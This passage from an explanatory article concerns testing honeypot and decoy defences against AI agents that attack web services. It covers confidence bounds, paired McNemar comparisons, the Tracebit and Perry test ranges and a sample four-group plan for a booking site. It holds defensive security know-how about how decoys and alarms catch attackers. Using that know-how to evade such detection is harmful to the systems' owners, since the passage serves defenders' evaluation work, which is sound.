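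| Runs, all without a break-in | Highest plausible rate, one-sided 95% | Highest plausible rate, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 59 | 5% | 6% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.2% |

The one-sided figure is an upper limit on the rate. The two-sided figure is stricter because it comes from an interval that also allows for error in the other direction. Roh and colleagues use the two-sided figure, so their zero out of 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 17%.

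With one break-in, the tester needs 93 runs instead of 59. The tester must choose the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the result looks good reduces the confidence below 95%.

The runs also have to be independent. Fifty-nine attacks on one flaw show how well the defence guards that flaw, but give little evidence of how well it guards others.

### Comparing results on the same tasks

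Tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so a tester learns more by using the same tasks in every group and comparing the outcomes in pairs. The exact McNemar test uses only the tasks whose outcomes differ between the two groups, because the rest don't help to tell the groups apart. If the defence made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either group.

Claude Opus 4.8 attacked Roh and colleagues' 40 development tasks with and without the defence, and the outcome differed on 23. The agent broke in only without the defence on 22 of these tasks, and only with it on one. If the defence had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 175,000 times.

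At least six tasks have to change outcome, all in the same direction, for the result to pass the usual 5% threshold. If the defence had no effect, the probability of all the changes going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3% for six tasks and 6% for five. So if the agent succeeds on only five tasks without the defence, the test can't reach the threshold, however good the defence is.

Counting break-ins can't show which of two defences is better if both prevent them all. Roh and colleagues therefore also recorded how quickly the router confirmed the attacker and how many attack requests reached the real application before then.

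### Tools for running the test

Tracebit built its test range, the Deception Factory, to repeat such experiments quickly. The range can run 120 copies of a simulated AWS environment at once. The most elaborate scenario imitates a pharmaceutical company, with staff roles, backups, working code and several routes from a weak account to sensitive data. Tracebit sets up a blank copy for each model and another as its control, records everything the agent does, and repeats each combination ten times. One of Tracebit's agents can install a new trap, run the experiment and report whether the attacker's score changed, so testing an idea takes minutes.

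The range is an in-house tool and covers only AWS. Perry, the software behind the experiments in *Perry*, is meant for other researchers and network operators. The user describes three things separately:

- the network, including its computers, weaknesses and valuable data
- the attacker, as a series of stages such as "infect web servers" and "find credentials"
- the defender, as a set of decoys and reactions, such as restoring any machine that touches a decoy.

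Perry turns these descriptions into commands on virtual machines. The attacker and defender don't refer to particular machines, so both work in any of Perry's five networks of 20 to 50 computers. One defence took 44 lines of code instead of 467, and connecting an attacker driven by a language model took 52 lines. The researchers ran 55 combinations with Perry.

Testing a defence on more than one network is useful because its advantage may not carry over. In a network modelled on the Colonial Pipeline breach, a mix of honeypots and fake credentials delayed an attacker 18% more than a layered arrangement of decoys did. In the network modelled on Equifax, the two defences worked equally well.

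Perry can't test an attack that nobody has thought of, and testing on large networks is expensive. The researchers estimate that the same number of experiments on a company network of 10,000 computers would cost about $50,000 in cloud charges. A defender who only wants to test a fake web service can use Honeyval, whose code Vero and colleagues have published. It includes real vulnerable and secure versions of its 16 applications, and tests of whether the honeypot answers ordinary requests correctly.

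### A plan for a small web service

Suppose a company runs a booking website with one application and one database. To divert attackers, it wants to add a fake administrator page, two honeytokens and a router that moves anyone who touches them to an isolated copy. The numbers below are a suggestion, not an established standard.

The company prepares 30 versions of its replica, each with a different test flaw taken from old bugs in its own code or published flaws in software it uses. It tunes the defence on 10 versions and keeps 20 for the final test. Three agents, each running a different current model, attack each of the 20, making 60 pairings of agent and version. In half of the pairings, chosen at random, the company warns the agent about decoys. It gives each pairing the same brief in all four groups.

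| Group | Known weaknesses | Test flaw | What follows an alarm | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Open | Open | Nothing | 60 |
| Hardening | Fixed | Open | Nothing | 60 |
| Blocking | Fixed | Open | An error page | 60 |
| Full defence | Fixed | Open | The isolated copy | 60 |

Each run lasts up to two hours, so with 20 replicas working at once, the 240 runs take at most about a day. The models would cost about $1,000 at the prices in Tracebit's October experiment, which were roughly $3 for a run without the extra traps and $8 for one with them.

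During the attacks, the company also simulates honest visitors. It runs 300 scripted sessions that log in, search, upload files and make bookings, and 60 sessions in which AI assistants do ordinary jobs for customers. If none of the scripted sessions sets off an alarm, the false-alarm rate for visitors like these is probably below 1%.

The main measure is real compromise by each minute. The company also records when the alarm came, how many attack requests reached the real site before it, and how long the agent stayed busy afterwards. It writes down these rules before starting:

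1. The test counts only if attackers break into the real site in at least 80% of runs without a defence and half of those with hardening, and if no more than 10% of runs in any group are invalid.
2. Blocking or the full defence is worth adding only if it lets through fewer attacks than hardening alone, with a probability below 5% on the paired test.
3. The full defence is worth its extra cost only if it beats blocking on the same test, or if it keeps attackers busy for 15 minutes after the alarm in at least half the runs and somebody is available to use that time.
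4. If a scripted visitor sets off an alarm, the company moves the bait and repeats the honest sessions. If an AI assistant does, the automatic response must be brief and easy to reverse.

If the 60 runs with the full defence were independent, the lack of break-ins would put the attackers' success rate below 5%. The runs aren't quite independent, because three agents attack each version. Counting each version once gives no break-ins in 20, and the two-sided confidence interval then allows a success rate of up to about 17%. The company should quote both figures.

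When a major new model comes out, the company can run it against each of the 20 versions twice, once with hardening alone and once with the chosen defence, for a total of 40 runs. One break-in wouldn't prove that the defence had stopped working, but it would be a good reason to repeat the whole test with new flaws.
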